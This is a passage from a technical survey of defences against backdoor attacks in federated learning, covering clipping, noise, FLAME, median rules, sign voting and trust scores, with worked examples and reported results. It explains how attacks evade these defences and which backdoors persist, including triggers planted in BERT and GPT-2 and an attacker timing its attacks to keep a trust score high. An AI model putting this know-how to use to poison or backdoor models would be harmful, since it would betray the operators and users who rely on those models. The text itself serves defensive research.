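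Dao and colleagues tested clipping against both kinds of attack, using the same fixed trigger on CIFAR-10. When the attackers scaled up their updates and attacked in a single round, clipping cut the attack success rate from 99.4% to zero. When they attacked over 300 rounds without scaling, clipping cut the rate only from 58% to 49%, probably because the unscaled updates were about as long as honest ones and the limit hardly affected them. After this longer attack ended, the success rate stayed above 50% for 127 rounds with clipping, compared with 263 without it. On FEMNIST, clipping didn't lower the success rate of the long attack.

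### What noise does to a backdoor and to convergence

The server can also add noise to the global model after aggregation. It draws a random number for each parameter from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and adds the number to that parameter.

Suppose that an attacker shifts one parameter by 0.1 per round and that the noise added each round has standard deviation σ = 0.5. After one round, the shift is a fifth of the typical noise, so the noise can easily mask it. But if the attacker continues and nothing counteracts the shift, it grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the typical accumulated noise grows only with the square root. After 25 rounds, both are 2.5. After 100 rounds, the shift is 10 and the typical noise is 5, so the noise mainly delays a persistent attack rather than preventing it.

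Honest updates also accumulate, so a model can learn despite the noise, but it can't settle. In the toy model, FedAvg halves the distance to the solution in each round, and the server then adds new noise. The model eventually fluctuates around 2 with a standard deviation of about 1.15σ, which keeps the average loss about 1.3σ² above its minimum however long training runs. If the server also halves every update, the standard deviation rises to about 1.5σ because the model recovers from each disturbance more slowly. A server that clips heavily can therefore tolerate less noise.

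### Weak noise and differential privacy

Sun and colleagues called the combination of clipping and a small amount of noise "weak" differential privacy. Clipping alone, with a limit of 5, hadn't stopped their attack. Adding noise with σ = 0.025 weakened the backdoor further without hurting accuracy much. They chose the amount of noise by its effect on attacks and offered no rule for setting it.

Differential privacy itself is a mathematical guarantee. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one element and any set S of possible models,

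P(model in S, first dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S, second dataset) + δ

For backdoors, the element is one client's entire dataset and S is the set of models with a working backdoor. If an attack-free run has a 1% chance of producing such a model, then with ε = 1 and a negligible δ, one malicious client can raise the chance to at most 2.7%. Each additional attacker multiplies this limit by e (about 2.7), so four attackers could raise the chance to about 55%.

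A guarantee this strong usually takes far more noise than weak differential privacy adds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found in 2018 that clipping and noise strong enough to defeat their attack also greatly reduced main-task accuracy. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro compared weak noise with a version in which clients add enough noise for a real guarantee. On Reddit comments, two backdoors worked 57% and 55% of the time with weak noise, and 45% and 43% of the time with the real guarantee (ε = 1.7). In another experiment, a guarantee with ε = 2.5 cut backdoor success from 14% to 10%, but accuracy fell to 67%.

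*FAROS* includes a more recent test of weak differential privacy, with 20 of 200 clients in each round and α = 0.4. Each cell gives the percentage under FedAvg, then with the defence.

| Dataset | Attack | Accuracy | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Model replacement | 85.2 → 81.3 | 65.2 → 19.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Constrain-and-scale | 87.4 → 79.3 | 13.9 → 24.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Edge-case | 88.2 → 72.1 | 63.7 → 15.8 |
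| EMNIST digits | Model replacement | 99.1 → 98.7 | 95.7 → 9.2 |
| EMNIST digits | Constrain-and-scale | 98.6 → 98.5 | 53.2 → 51.5 |
| EMNIST digits | Edge-case | 99.1 → 98.7 | 88.4 → 85.0 |

Bagdasaryan and colleagues designed the constrain-and-scale attack to evade anomaly detectors. The edge-case attack uses rare images as triggers and keeps the malicious model close to the global one. The defence worked well against model replacement, which depends on very large updates. Against the other two attacks, it either gave little or no protection or, in the CIFAR-10 edge-case test, lowered accuracy by 16 points.

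### Certified predictions with CRFL

A certified defence comes with a proof that, under stated conditions, a backdoor can't change a given prediction. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, introduced one for federated learning:

1. After each aggregation, the server clips the whole global model, rather than the updates, to length ρ.
2. It adds noise and sends the noisy model to the clients. It skips this step in the last round.
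3. After training, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model.
4. The copies vote on each test input. If the vote is too close, the system gives no answer.

The proof compares a training run that includes the attack with an imaginary run that doesn't. Noise makes the two runs' models statistically similar, and later honest rounds can't make them less so. If the models are similar enough and the vote is clear enough, both runs must give the same answer. The result is a certified radius for each test input. A trigger that changes the attackers' training examples by less than this radius can't change the prediction. For R identical attackers, the formula is

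radius = σ/(R·a·K) × √(v/(2P))

Here σ is the noise in the round of the attack, and K measures how quickly gradients change with the data. Each attacker's strength, a, includes its weight in the average, the factor by which it scales up its update, and the share of its examples it poisons. The quantity v grows with the winning margin in the vote.

P starts at 1, and each honest round after the attack multiplies it by the probability that a normal variable stays within ρ/σ standard deviations of its mean. In theory, P shrinks towards zero and the radius grows without limit. With ρ/σ = 2, 50 rounds would roughly triple the radius, but the noise in each parameter would be half the maximum length of the entire model, which would make the model useless. With ρ/σ = 5, 50 rounds change P by less than 0.01%. Xie and colleagues found in experiments that longer training didn't increase the largest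 radius they could certify.

The guarantee holds only if all the attackers attack in the same round and behave honestly afterwards, and if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), which rules out ordinary neural networks. The experiments used logistic regression. The server also has to assume values for R and a, which it can't observe. A certified prediction may still be wrong, because the proof shows only that a run without the attack would have given the same prediction.

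Xie and colleagues found that adding more noise during training let them certify robustness against larger triggers but lowered accuracy. The loss of accuracy can be much greater for neural networks. In *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023), the noise needed to stop a strong attack in most rounds reduced the model's main-task accuracy by nearly half.

### FLAME's three steps

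Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, tried to reduce the noise needed by removing or shrinking the most harmful updates first. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It measures the cosine distance between every pair of clients' models, which depends on their directions and not their lengths.
2. It looks for a dense cluster containing more than half of the clients and discards every model outside it.
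3. It finds S, the median length of all the updates, including the discarded ones.
4. It clips the remaining updates to length S and averages them.
5. It adds noise with standard deviation σ = λS to every parameter, where λ is a small constant.

The median includes the discarded updates so that, as long as most clients are honest, the limit S stays within the range of honest update lengths even if the clustering rejects many honest clients. S also falls as honest updates get shorter during training. In a test on network traffic from household devices, a fixed limit of 0.5 stopped the backdoor but reduced accuracy to zero, while a fixed limit of 10 let the backdoor work every time once at least 35% of the attackers' data was poisoned.

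When clients' data differ, a median limit can suppress the updates of unusual clients. In the toy model, most clients have 0 as their best value, so S is half the model's distance from 0. As the model approaches 0, S shrinks, and so do the clipped updates of the two unusual clients. Even without the clustering step, the model settles at 0, as it would if the server had discarded those two clients.

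FLAME adds noise to counter attacks that its other steps miss. Clustering removes malicious models that point in an unusual direction, and clipping limits those with long updates. The remaining malicious models are close to the honest ones, so a little noise should erase their effect. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on the device traffic with 100 clients, 40 of them malicious. Each cell gives attack success, then accuracy, in per cent.

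| Noise (σ) | Noise only | With clustering | With clustering and clipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 80.5 | 0 / 100 |
| 0.08 | 3.5 / 66.7 | 0 / 66.7 | 0 / 100 |
| 0.10 | 0 / 54.2 | 0 / 66.1 | 0 / 87.6 |

Noise alone removed the backdoor only at a level that reduced accuracy by nearly half. With clustering and clipping, a tenth of that noise was enough. But every run in the test included noise, so clustering may have removed the backdoor by itself. In a separate test on the same dataset, clustering accepted only honest models. Clipping also raised accuracy from 80.5% to 100% at the same noise level, which is odd because, judging by the toy model, clipping should make noise more harmful.

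In a better test, 80 of the 200 clients were malicious and varied their share of poisoned data to fill the gap between malicious and honest models. About two-thirds of the models that clustering accepted were malicious, and the backdoor worked every time when clustering was the only defence. Adding clipping and noise blocked the backdoor every time, and accuracy was 100%.

It is not clear why so little noise would be enough. For CIFAR-10, λ was 0.001 and the model had about 2.7 million parameters, so the full noise vector was about 1.6 times as long as the median update. But in any one direction, the noise was typically only 0.001S. If one of 11 accepted updates is malicious and has length S, it moves the average by 0.09S in its own direction, about 90 times the noise there. The noise can't mask a push of that size. It might still disrupt a backdoor that depends on many finely balanced parameters,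 and clipping may account for much of the protection.

Differential privacy doesn't explain it either. Nguyen and colleagues derived λ from the formula for differential privacy, but they used ε values between 395 and 4,191. For CIFAR-10, ε was 3,705, which makes e^ε a number with about 1,600 digits. Differential privacy uses e^ε to bound probabilities, and since no probability exceeds 1, a bound this large rules out nothing. Their theorem that a sufficiently private model is free of backdoors therefore guarantees no protection at these settings.

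FLAME nonetheless performed well in its original tests. On CIFAR-10, it cut the success rate of the constrain-and-scale attack from 82% to zero, with 91.9% accuracy compared with 92.2% in a run without an attack. Clipping and noise without clustering also stopped the attack, but accuracy was only 78.9%. On Reddit comments, FLAME cut attack success from 100% to zero and lowered next-word accuracy by only 0.3 points. Accuracy fell more against the edge-case attack on CIFAR-10, from 84.3% to 79.3%, while attack success fell from 43% to 4%.

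Nguyen and colleagues also measured convergence directly, which few studies of backdoor defences do. They trained models from random starting parameters on the device traffic, with no attackers. Training with FLAME took an average of 1.67 extra rounds, and at most four, to reach 99% of the accuracy of undefended training. This is encouraging, but the task is easy enough for undefended models to reach 100% accuracy, so the result is weak evidence about how much FLAME would slow training on harder tasks.

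### FLAME in later evaluations

Later results are much less favourable. Dao and colleagues tested five attacks on CIFAR-10, and FLAME didn't reduce the success of any of them. The earlier comparison showed that a fixed trigger succeeded more often with FLAME than without it. FLAME also raised the success rate from 38% to 50% when each attacker planted a piece of the trigger, and from 47% to 58% when the triggers were rare images. Its clustering caught between 7% and 36% of the malicious updates, and clipping and noise didn't offset the ones it missed.

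Uneven data may not be the main explanation. Nguyen and colleagues found that FLAME still stopped constrain-and-scale when every client had images from only one class. However, they reported those results for a single round near convergence, while the attacks in BackFed lasted 300 rounds, which gave small malicious contributions far more time to build up.

In Abacha and colleagues' 2026 experiments, by contrast, FLAME caught nearly every attacker, but it also discarded many honest updates and lost a lot of accuracy. The server still added noise, although almost no malicious contribution was left to remove. Neither study supports the idea that clustering and clipping leave only a small malicious contribution that a little noise can remove. A server might do better to add noise only when it has reliable evidence that malicious updates are getting through.

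### Clipping, noise and filtering on language models

In *How Robust Are Language Models against Backdoors in Federated Learning?*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2025) compared norm clipping and weak noise, which perturb every update or model, with Multi-Krum and FLAME, which screen out suspicious updates. FLAME also perturbs what it keeps. Ten of the 100 clients took part in each round, and the attack ran from round 10 to round 30. Attackers made up 10% of clients in one set of runs and 20% in another.

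The first model was BERT, a language model that reads whole sentences, which the clients trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The second was GPT-2 Medium, which predicts the next word and has 355 million parameters. The clients trained it on Shakespeare. These are the attack success rates with 10% attackers:

| Model and trigger | Clipping | Weak noise | Multi-Krum and FLAME |
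| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, rare word (BadNet) | 50% at once | 100% almost at once | Below 10% |
| BERT, rare word (RIPPLe) | Above 90% after round 15 | 100% almost at once | Below 10% |
| BERT, paraphrased text | 61% on average | 61% on average | Below 50% |
| GPT-2, rare word | 94% within 12 rounds | 90% within 17 rounds | 0% |

RIPPLe trains the backdoor to conflict less with the main task. For the paraphrased text, the attacker has another language model reword the sentences, and the resulting style acts as the trigger. The review task has only two classes, so Kim and colleagues treated 50% as the chance rate.

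Screening was far better against rare words, but it failed when the attackers trained GPT-2 on whole sentences of profanity and hate speech. Attack success reached about 70% within ten rounds under both Multi-Krum and FLAME, close to the 68% under clipping. The malicious updates in this attack look statistically similar to honest ones.

Clipping may not be as weak as the table suggests, because Kim and colleagues don't report the limit they used. Their formula also divides by the squared length of the update instead of the length. With a limit of 4, the formula would shrink an update of length 8 to 0.5 instead of 4. They write the cosine distance with squared lengths too, so this may be only a notation error. Their weak-noise defence also appears to have added noise without clipping, unlike the original method, which could explain why it did worse than clipping on BERT.

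Screening took longer than perturbing. For GPT-2, aggregation took 3.9 seconds with a perturbing defence, 27 seconds with a screening one and 63 seconds with FLAME. Most of the extra time comes from comparing every pair of updates, so it grows with the square of the number of clients in a round. Kim and colleagues suggest adding a light perturbation step to Multi-Krum as an alternative to FLAME that needs less computation. They report no main-task accuracy for any of the defences, so the comparison doesn't show whether the screened models learned their tasks as well as the others.

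## Medians, sign votes and the server's step size

A server can also limit attackers' influence one parameter at a time, without evaluating whole updates. For each parameter, it combines the clients' values using a rule that a few clients can't easily dominate. Some rules use the sizes of the values, and others count how many clients' values would move the parameter up or down. The server's learning rate then determines how far the model moves, which affects how fast it learns both the main task and a backdoor.

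### The median and the trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median is the middle value for each parameter. The trimmed mean drops the k highest and k lowest values and averages the rest.

Suppose five honest clients send 0, 1, 1, 4 and 9 for one parameter. Their average is 3. With k = 1, the trimmed mean averages 1, 1 and 4, which gives 2. The median is 1. Even without an attack, the parameter moves only two-thirds as far as it should under the trimmed mean and a third as far under the median.

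The three rules give different results because the clients' values are skewed. If the clients had sent 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, all three would have given 3. Skew does lasting damage when the same clients send the large values in every round. If the clients' best values for the parameter are 0, 1, 1, 4 and 9, FedAvg settles at 3, the trimmed mean at 2 and the median at 1, however long training runs.

In return, the trimmed mean and median protect the server against extreme values. If an attacker joins the five clients and sends 1,000, the average jumps to 169, but the trimmed mean is only 3.75 and the median 2.5.

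These rules can also stop learning altogether. Suppose five clients each need to change a different one of five parameters by 5, perhaps because each has pictures of a different class. For each parameter, the clients send four zeros and a 5. The average moves every parameter by 1, but the median and the trimmed mean are both 0, so those rules change nothing. Karimireddy and colleagues found something similar on MNIST, where a model trained with the median learned only the most common classes.

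### When honest updates are close to zero

Despite what the last example suggests, the median can fail to block a backdoor that only the attacker is pushing, because honest clients' updates contain noise. It would block the backdoor if honest clients sent exactly zero.

Wang, Koyejo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks* that well-designed neural networks tend to have flat loss landscapes, so many parameters can change without much effect on ordinary examples. Honest gradients for those parameters are small, and noise can easily flip their signs.

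Suppose five honest clients send updates of −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.1 to a parameter. Their median is −0.1. Two attackers then send +0.1 each, and the median of all seven becomes +0.1. The attackers have reversed the parameter's direction without sending anything unusual. The new median is still close to the honest average of −0.08, so it would satisfy a theorem that limits the size of the error. But if this happens in every round, the parameter keeps moving in the direction the attackers want.

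Dao and colleagues found much the same contrast between subtle and obvious attacks in BackFed. These are attack success rates, in per cent, for the fixed trigger. The long attack lasts 300 rounds, and the short one uses scaled-up updates in a single round.

| Rule | Long, CIFAR-10 | Long, FEMNIST | Short, CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 58.2 | 65.2 | 99.4 |
| Median | 59.5 | 26.4 | 49.8 |
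| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 85.6 | 0.8 |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The trimmed mean nearly eliminates the short attack but makes the long one more successful than under FedAvg. Dao and colleagues attribute the failure of both rules against long attacks to the attackers' low share of poisoned data, which keeps their updates close to ordinary ones. The short attack succeeds 49.8% of the time under the median, which is odd because the median is the most heavily trimmed mean. Some of these successes may be ordinary misclassifications by a weaker model.

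### The robust learning rate

Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending Against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, proposed a rule that uses signs to decide which way the server should step. For each parameter:

1. The server counts +1 for every client that raised the parameter and −1 for every client that lowered it, and adds up the votes.
2. If the total is at least θ in either direction, the server moves the parameter by η times the average update, as FedAvg does.
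3. Otherwise, it moves the parameter by −η times the average update, which is the same distance the opposite way.

The third step is there because little agreement on a parameter may mean that mainly the attackers are pushing it. If so, its average update points towards the backdoor, and a backward step moves the model away from it.

The threshold θ must exceed the number of attackers, f, or they could reach it alone on a parameter that honest clients leave unchanged. It also can't exceed n − 2f, where n is the total number of clients, or the attackers could block a change that every honest client votes for. With ten clients, two of them attackers, θ can be anything from 3 to 6.

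Some disagreement between clients does no harm. In the toy model from earlier sections, eight clients have a best value of 0 and two have a best value of 10, so the votes add up to −6 while the parameter is between 0 and 10. With θ = 4, the server steps forward and the model reaches the correct value of 2, as it would under FedAvg. Multi-Krum and the median would both have ignored the two unusual clients.

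A more even split is much worse. Suppose that six clients have a best value of 0 and four have a best value of 10, so the correct shared value is 4. Each client's update again covers half the distance to its best value. If the parameter is at 3, the six send −1.5 and the four send +3.5. The average is +0.5, which is the right step, but the votes add up to only −2. The server therefore steps backwards to 2.5. The distance from the correct value grows by half in every round:

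3 → 2.5 → 1.75 → 0.63 → −1.06

Below zero, all ten clients vote to raise the parameter, so the server moves it up to 1.47. There the clients disagree again, and the next steps move the parameter away from 4. It ends up swinging between about −2 and 2. A smaller η would narrow the swings, but the parameter would hover around 0, the edge of the range where clients disagree. All ten clients are honest, but the rule has reversed useful learning because their data differ.

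### What the convergence proof assumes

Ozdayi and colleagues proved a convergence result for a version of FedAvg in which each client computes its gradient on all its data. The proof assumes that gradients change smoothly and that each parameter has less than a 25% chance of missing the threshold. It also assumes that the gradient noise is independent and roughly symmetric, with limited variance. Even under these assumptions, the error bound includes a constant term that more rounds don't reduce.

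The 25% condition is stricter than necessary when the only problem is noise. Suppose that a parameter should go up and that each of ten clients independently sends +1 with probability 60% and −1 with probability 40%. With θ = 4, the votes miss the threshold in 56% of rounds, and the server reverses its step in those rounds. The parameter still rises at 72% of its FedAvg speed, because the average is larger in the rounds when clients agree.

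In the six-and-four example, however, the clients disagree persistently. The chance of missing the threshold is 100% everywhere between 0 and 10, and the parameter moves away from the solution. The proof effectively assumes that honest clients mostly agree about every parameter, but uneven data can prevent this.

In two of the original experiments by Ozdayi and colleagues, the rule cut attack success to zero, while accuracy fell from 98.5% to 95.2% in one and from 93.3% to 92.6% in the other. In BackFed's attack-free run from scratch, however, the rule reached only 27.9% accuracy, compared with 74.8% for FedAvg. BackFed's task was harder, its clients' data were uneven, and its low server learning rate may have slowed training, so it isn't clear how much of the accuracy gap comes from reversed steps. A run with the same settings but evenly split client data would help to settle this.

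The low accuracy also makes the rule's security results hard to interpret. On FEMNIST, the rule held four of BackFed's five attacks to success rates of 0.3% or less, including A3FL, which succeeded 60% of the time under FedAvg. Dao and colleagues suggest that reversing malicious updates breaks the link between the target class and the features that the trigger imitates. A simpler possibility is that the model now rarely predicted the target class at all.

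### Freezing disputed parameters

Wang and colleagues also count signs, but their invariant aggregator does something gentler with the parameters on which clients disagree. It has two steps:

1. If too few clients agree on a parameter's direction, the server leaves that parameter unchanged for the round.
2. For every other parameter, it applies the trimmed mean.

The second step closes a gap in the robust learning rate, which checks whether clients agree on the sign of an update but still applies their average. If eight honest clients send −1 and two attackers send +20, the sign votes sum to −6, and the absolute value of 6 passes a threshold of 4. But the average is +3.2, so the parameter moves in the attackers' direction even though most clients voted against it. A trimmed mean with k = 2 gives −1, the value the honest clients sent.

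The six-and-four example shows how differently the rules treat disagreement among honest clients. Suppose the parameter is at 7, the correct value is 4, both sign rules use a threshold of 4 votes, and η = 1.

| Rule | Next step | Where the parameter ends up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | −1.5 | 4 |
| Trimmed mean (k = 2) | −1.8 | 3.3 |
| Median | −3.5 | 0 |
| Robust learning rate | +1.5 | Swings between about 7 and 13 |
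| Invariant aggregator | 0 | 7 |

The invariant aggregator doesn't undo what the model has learned, but it can't finish training it either. The parameter stays where it was when the clients began to disagree, so its final value depends on the starting point and could be anywhere between 0 and 10.

Freezing also doesn't remove an existing backdoor. If an attacker has already moved a parameter and the honest clients disagree on which way to move it, the attacker's change stays. The robust learning rate would step against the average, which could remove the backdoor or strengthen it, depending on the average's direction.

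Wang and colleagues proved that sign agreement and trimming are together necessary and sufficient to mitigate backdoors under their assumptions. They assume, among other things, that the attacker's ideal model lies outside the region spanned by the honest clients' ideal models. In the example, this would exclude an attacker who wants the parameter to be 7. The region grows as the clients differ more, so the assumption excludes more attacks. The proof also can't cover an attacker who wants the same thing as an unusual honest client, such as the phone user whose bank the model learns to suggest.

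Across phishing emails, CIFAR-10 and Twitter posts, the method reduced attack success by 61.6% on average relative to FedAvg and reduced accuracy by 1.2%. The robust learning rate lost much more accuracy in BackFed, but the settings differ, and the average loss can be small even if many parameters froze on one dataset.

### The server learning rate

Every rule so far produces a step, which the server can multiply by its learning rate, η. Dao and colleagues varied η under FedAvg during a fixed-trigger attack. With a higher rate, the model learned faster and the attack succeeded more often, because recent malicious updates had more influence. The backdoor also faded faster once the attack stopped. With η = 0.1, the model learned more slowly and the backdoor lasted longer.

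A small calculation reproduces this pattern. Suppose nine of ten clients are honest and their data pull one parameter towards 0, while the tenth is an attacker who pulls it towards 10. Each client's update covers only 1% of the distance to its target value, because the parameter has little effect on ordinary examples. Under FedAvg, the parameter moves towards 1, and η changes only the speed.

| η | After 300 rounds of attack | After 300 more clean rounds |
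| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A low rate looks like a good defence in the first column but a bad one in the second. In the 2025 version of BackFed, Dao and colleagues recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise. In this calculation, a rate of 0.5 is much worse than 0.1 during the attack and only slightly better after it. The best choice depends on how long the attack lasts and how much clean training follows, and an operator may know neither. Lowering η late in training helps a model converge, but it would also preserve any remaining backdoor.

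Larger steps may also be why BackFed's fixed-trigger backdoor faded much sooner under the median than under FedAvg on CIFAR-10. It also faded quickly under the trimmed mean, after 20 rounds. But on FEMNIST, the backdoor lasted about as long under the trimmed mean (49 rounds) as under FedAvg (48), so step size can't be the whole explanation.

### When clean training removes a backdoor

The parameter in the calculation returns to zero even without a defence, because honest clients keep training. Convergence on clean data can therefore remove a backdoor, so a defence that slows honest learning can preserve one.

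This works only if training on honest clients' data weakens the backdoor. When the trigger is a small patch, the model has memorised a link between the patch and the target class. According to Dao and colleagues, continued training on correctly labelled images weakens that link by reinforcing the natural features of each class. A backdoor that uses rare images is harder to remove because honest clients have few similar examples. On FEMNIST under FedAvg, the patch backdoor's success rate stayed above 50% for 48 rounds after the attack, compared with 198 rounds for the rare-image backdoor.

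Backdoors can fade even less in language models. Dao and colleagues used model replacement to plant a trigger sentence in a next-word model trained on Reddit comments and in a classifier that labels tweets as positive or negative. Attack success stayed above 95% through 200 rounds of clean training. Honest users almost never write the trigger sentence, so their data do little to correct the models' responses to it.

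Some attacks, such as Neurotoxin and Chameleon, aim to make a backdoor last. Chameleon does this by adapting the features that the backdoor uses. Dao and colleagues found that both attacks depended on the malicious clients sharing a training set. When each malicious client had different data, their updates pointed in different directions and overlapped more with the parameters that honest clients were changing, which made the backdoor less durable.

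Many federated systems fine-tune large models with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small add-on matrices whose size depends on the rank, a setting the operator chooses. *Watch Out for the Lifespan* (2025) found in its experiments that a well-planted backdoor lasted longer when the rank was lower. An operator who lowers the rank to send less data may therefore also slow the removal of a backdoor.

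### The clients' learning rate

Raising the server's learning rate speeds up both honest and malicious updates. Raising the learning rate honest clients use in local training can change the balance between them. In the calculation above, if honest updates covered 2% of the distance and the attacker's still covered 1%, the parameter would move toward 0.53 instead of 1 and would return to zero about twice as fast after the attack.

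*On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) tests the effect of honest clients' learning rate against an attacker who only relabels some of its training data. Raising the rate from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered the backdoor's peak accuracy by 13 percentage points and cut the number of rounds it lasted by up to 79.8%. A rate of 0.2 gave much of the benefit, with main-task accuracy similar to that at 0.05.

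*On Hyperparameters and Backdoor Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* found that careful choices of honest clients' learning rate, batch size and number of local passes weakened attacks regardless of the settings malicious clients used. This matters because an attacker can ignore the operator's settings and raise its own learning rate. Some published defences may therefore have looked necessary partly because the undefended baseline was poorly tuned. Unlike most defences, tuning doesn't have to harm convergence, at least until the learning rate gets so high that honest training becomes unstable.

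### FLAC and the Adam optimiser

An adaptive optimiser gives each parameter its own step size. Adam, for example, keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Parameters with small gradients therefore still take reasonably large steps.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Granularity Clustering Approach for Federated Backdoor Defense with the Adam Optimizer*, combined Adam with filtering and clipping in a defence called FLAC. The clients run Adam, and the server does the rest:

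1. It measures how far apart each pair of clients is, using both the directions of their models and the directions in which the models have recently changed. The output layer counts for more than the other layers.
2. It links all the clients into a tree by the shortest available connections, cuts the longest link, and flags the more tightly packed of the two groups. The reasoning is that attackers share a goal and so resemble one another.
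3. It also groups the clients by density, with an algorithm called DBSCAN. If they form a single cluster, it concludes that there are no attackers. Otherwise, it flags the most spread-out cluster.
4. It removes everyone flagged by either method, unless that would be more than half of the clients.
5. It clips the remaining models to a length based on the average and spread of their parameters, then averages them.

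One clustering step treats a tight group as a sign of attack and the other a loose group, which helps them catch different attackers. On a dataset of household electricity use, the tree identified 170 attackers and DBSCAN 165, with only 122 in common, so together they found 213. However, honest clients can also form a tight group if their data is similar, or a loose one if it is unusual.

FLAC's convergence proof assumes smooth losses, limited noise and gradients, and a filter that keeps at least half of the clients. It also assumes that every entry of a client's squared gradient stays above some positive constant, which stops Adam from dividing by something close to zero. Taken literally, this last assumption means that no client's loss can have an ordinary minimum, because a smoothly changing gradient that never gets close to zero can't change sign. Some terms in the proof's bound don't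 shrink with more rounds, and even a small gradient wouldn't guarantee a global optimum, so the result is weaker than the convergence to the global optimum that Yuan and colleagues describe.

In the experiments, FLAC trained about as well as FedAvg when nobody attacked, with a steadier accuracy curve. Yuan and colleagues show this for two time-series datasets. They then tested three attacks on images, where these were the accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

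| Attack | No defence | FLAC | Best other defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label flipping | 44.2 | 88.4 | 85.1 |
| Model poisoning | 45.0 | 85.4 | 85.0 |
| 3DFed | 43.5 | 87.6 | 86.8 |

Accuracy was 89.2% without an attack, so FLAC recovered most of what was lost under attack. But an attack that halves accuracy isn't behaving like a backdoor. Yuan and colleagues report no attack success rates, so we can't tell from these results whether any backdoor survived.

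Replacing Adam with ordinary gradient descent lowered FLAC's average accuracy on eight time-series datasets from 63.2% to 46.7%. Yuan and colleagues take this as evidence that Adam helps the server identify attackers. However, Adam also learned faster on one of these datasets, and every run stopped after 300 rounds, so faster training may account for much of the difference. Comparing the two optimisers without an attack would show how much of the difference comes from training speed.

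Removing clipping lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points on average. On a heartbeat dataset, removing it raised accuracy from 88.0% to 92.4%, and Yuan and colleagues suspect that clipping had been suppressing contributions from honest clients.

FLAC leaves the server's own step non-adaptive. Some federated systems do adapt it, and the documentation in decent-bench's *decent bench.algorithms.federated* gives the formula for one such method, FedAdagrad:

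xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η · mₜ / (√vₜ + ε)

Here mₜ is a running average of the aggregated updates, vₜ is the sum of their squares so far, and ε is a small constant. The division could help an attacker, because vₜ is tiny for a parameter that has barely moved, so even a small update produces a large step. Neurotoxin targets such parameters. A larger ε would limit the effect but also slow learning from honest clients when it depends on rarely changed parameters.

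## Keeping the useful part of suspicious updates

Rejecting a whole update loses whatever the client learned in that round, and even a malicious update contains some useful training on ordinary examples. Several recent defences try to keep some of it by checking rejected clients again, giving doubtful updates less weight, or removing only the layers that look poisoned. However, whatever the server readmits may carry the backdoor.

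### Checking rejected clients again

Ding, Yang and Huang (2025), in *FedDLAD*, built a filter that can pardon clients it has just rejected. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It scores each client's model by how closely it connects to its nearest neighbours, and splits the clients into a trusted and an untrusted group.
2. For every parameter, it works out a normal range from the quartiles of all the updates, and reverses the sign of any value outside that range.
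3. It averages the trusted updates to get a reference.
4. It measures the cosine similarity between each untrusted update and the reference. It pardons the most similar ones, up to a fixed number, as long as their similarity is positive.
5. It combines the two groups in proportion to the number of clients in each, so a pardoned client counts about as much as a trusted one.

Ding and colleagues tested their defence on three image datasets, adding its parts one at a time. With uneven data, the first split alone left attack success between 50% and 96%. Reversing the outlying values cut it to 8% or less. Pardoning then raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on average, with no consistent effect on attack success.

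Pardoning helped about as much when the data were spread evenly across clients, with an average gain of 1.2 points. No client is unusual in that case, so the gain probably comes from averaging more updates rather than from recovering rare data.

Pardoning may do little for unusual clients, as the toy model with eight clients at 0 and two unusual ones at 10 illustrates. Suppose the server flags those two as suspicious. While the model is above 10, every client's update lowers it, so the server pardons them. Once the model is below 10, their updates point the opposite way to the reference and the server rejects them. The model then settles at 0, as it would have without pardons. Real updates have millions of entries and can agree on some and not others, so the effect should be milder, but the rule still favours the rejected clients that are most like the majority.

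### Trust scores built up over rounds

A server can also use a client's record to decide whether a rejection was a mistake. *FedGrad* (Nguyen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) runs two filters on the final layer of each client's model, then checks the record of each client they flag. A client scores 0.25 for each round in which the filters flag it and 1 for each round in which they don't. The server clears a flagged client if its average score over all its rounds is above 0.75.

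A client that the filters flag in a share p of its rounds has an average of 1 − 0.75p, which is above 0.75 only if p is less than a third. The rule therefore clears clients that the filters flag occasionally by chance, but not a client with unusual data that they flag in most rounds. An attacker could also exploit the rule by behaving honestly most of the time. If it attacks in every fourth round and the filters flag it only then, its average is 0.81 and the server clears it each time.

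These are the results for a rare-image backdoor on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Filter | Detection | False rejection | Accuracy | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First filter | 95 | 36 | 81.6 | 48.2 |
| Second filter | 68 | 35 | 81.7 | 76.0 |
| Both | 100 | 43 | 81.8 | 3.0 |
| Both, with trust scores | 100 | 30 | 82.1 | 2.5 |

Trust scores cut false rejections by 13 points but raised accuracy by only about 0.4. In the first row, the attack still succeeded almost half the time when the filter caught 95% of malicious updates, which suggests that readmitting any rejected client is risky.

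Rescuing flagged updates also depends on the filters usually being right. In Abacha and colleagues' later comparison, FedGrad rejected more than half of honest updates on CIFAR-10. An honest client flagged in 60% of rounds has an average score of 0.55, so its record counts against it.

### Graded weights

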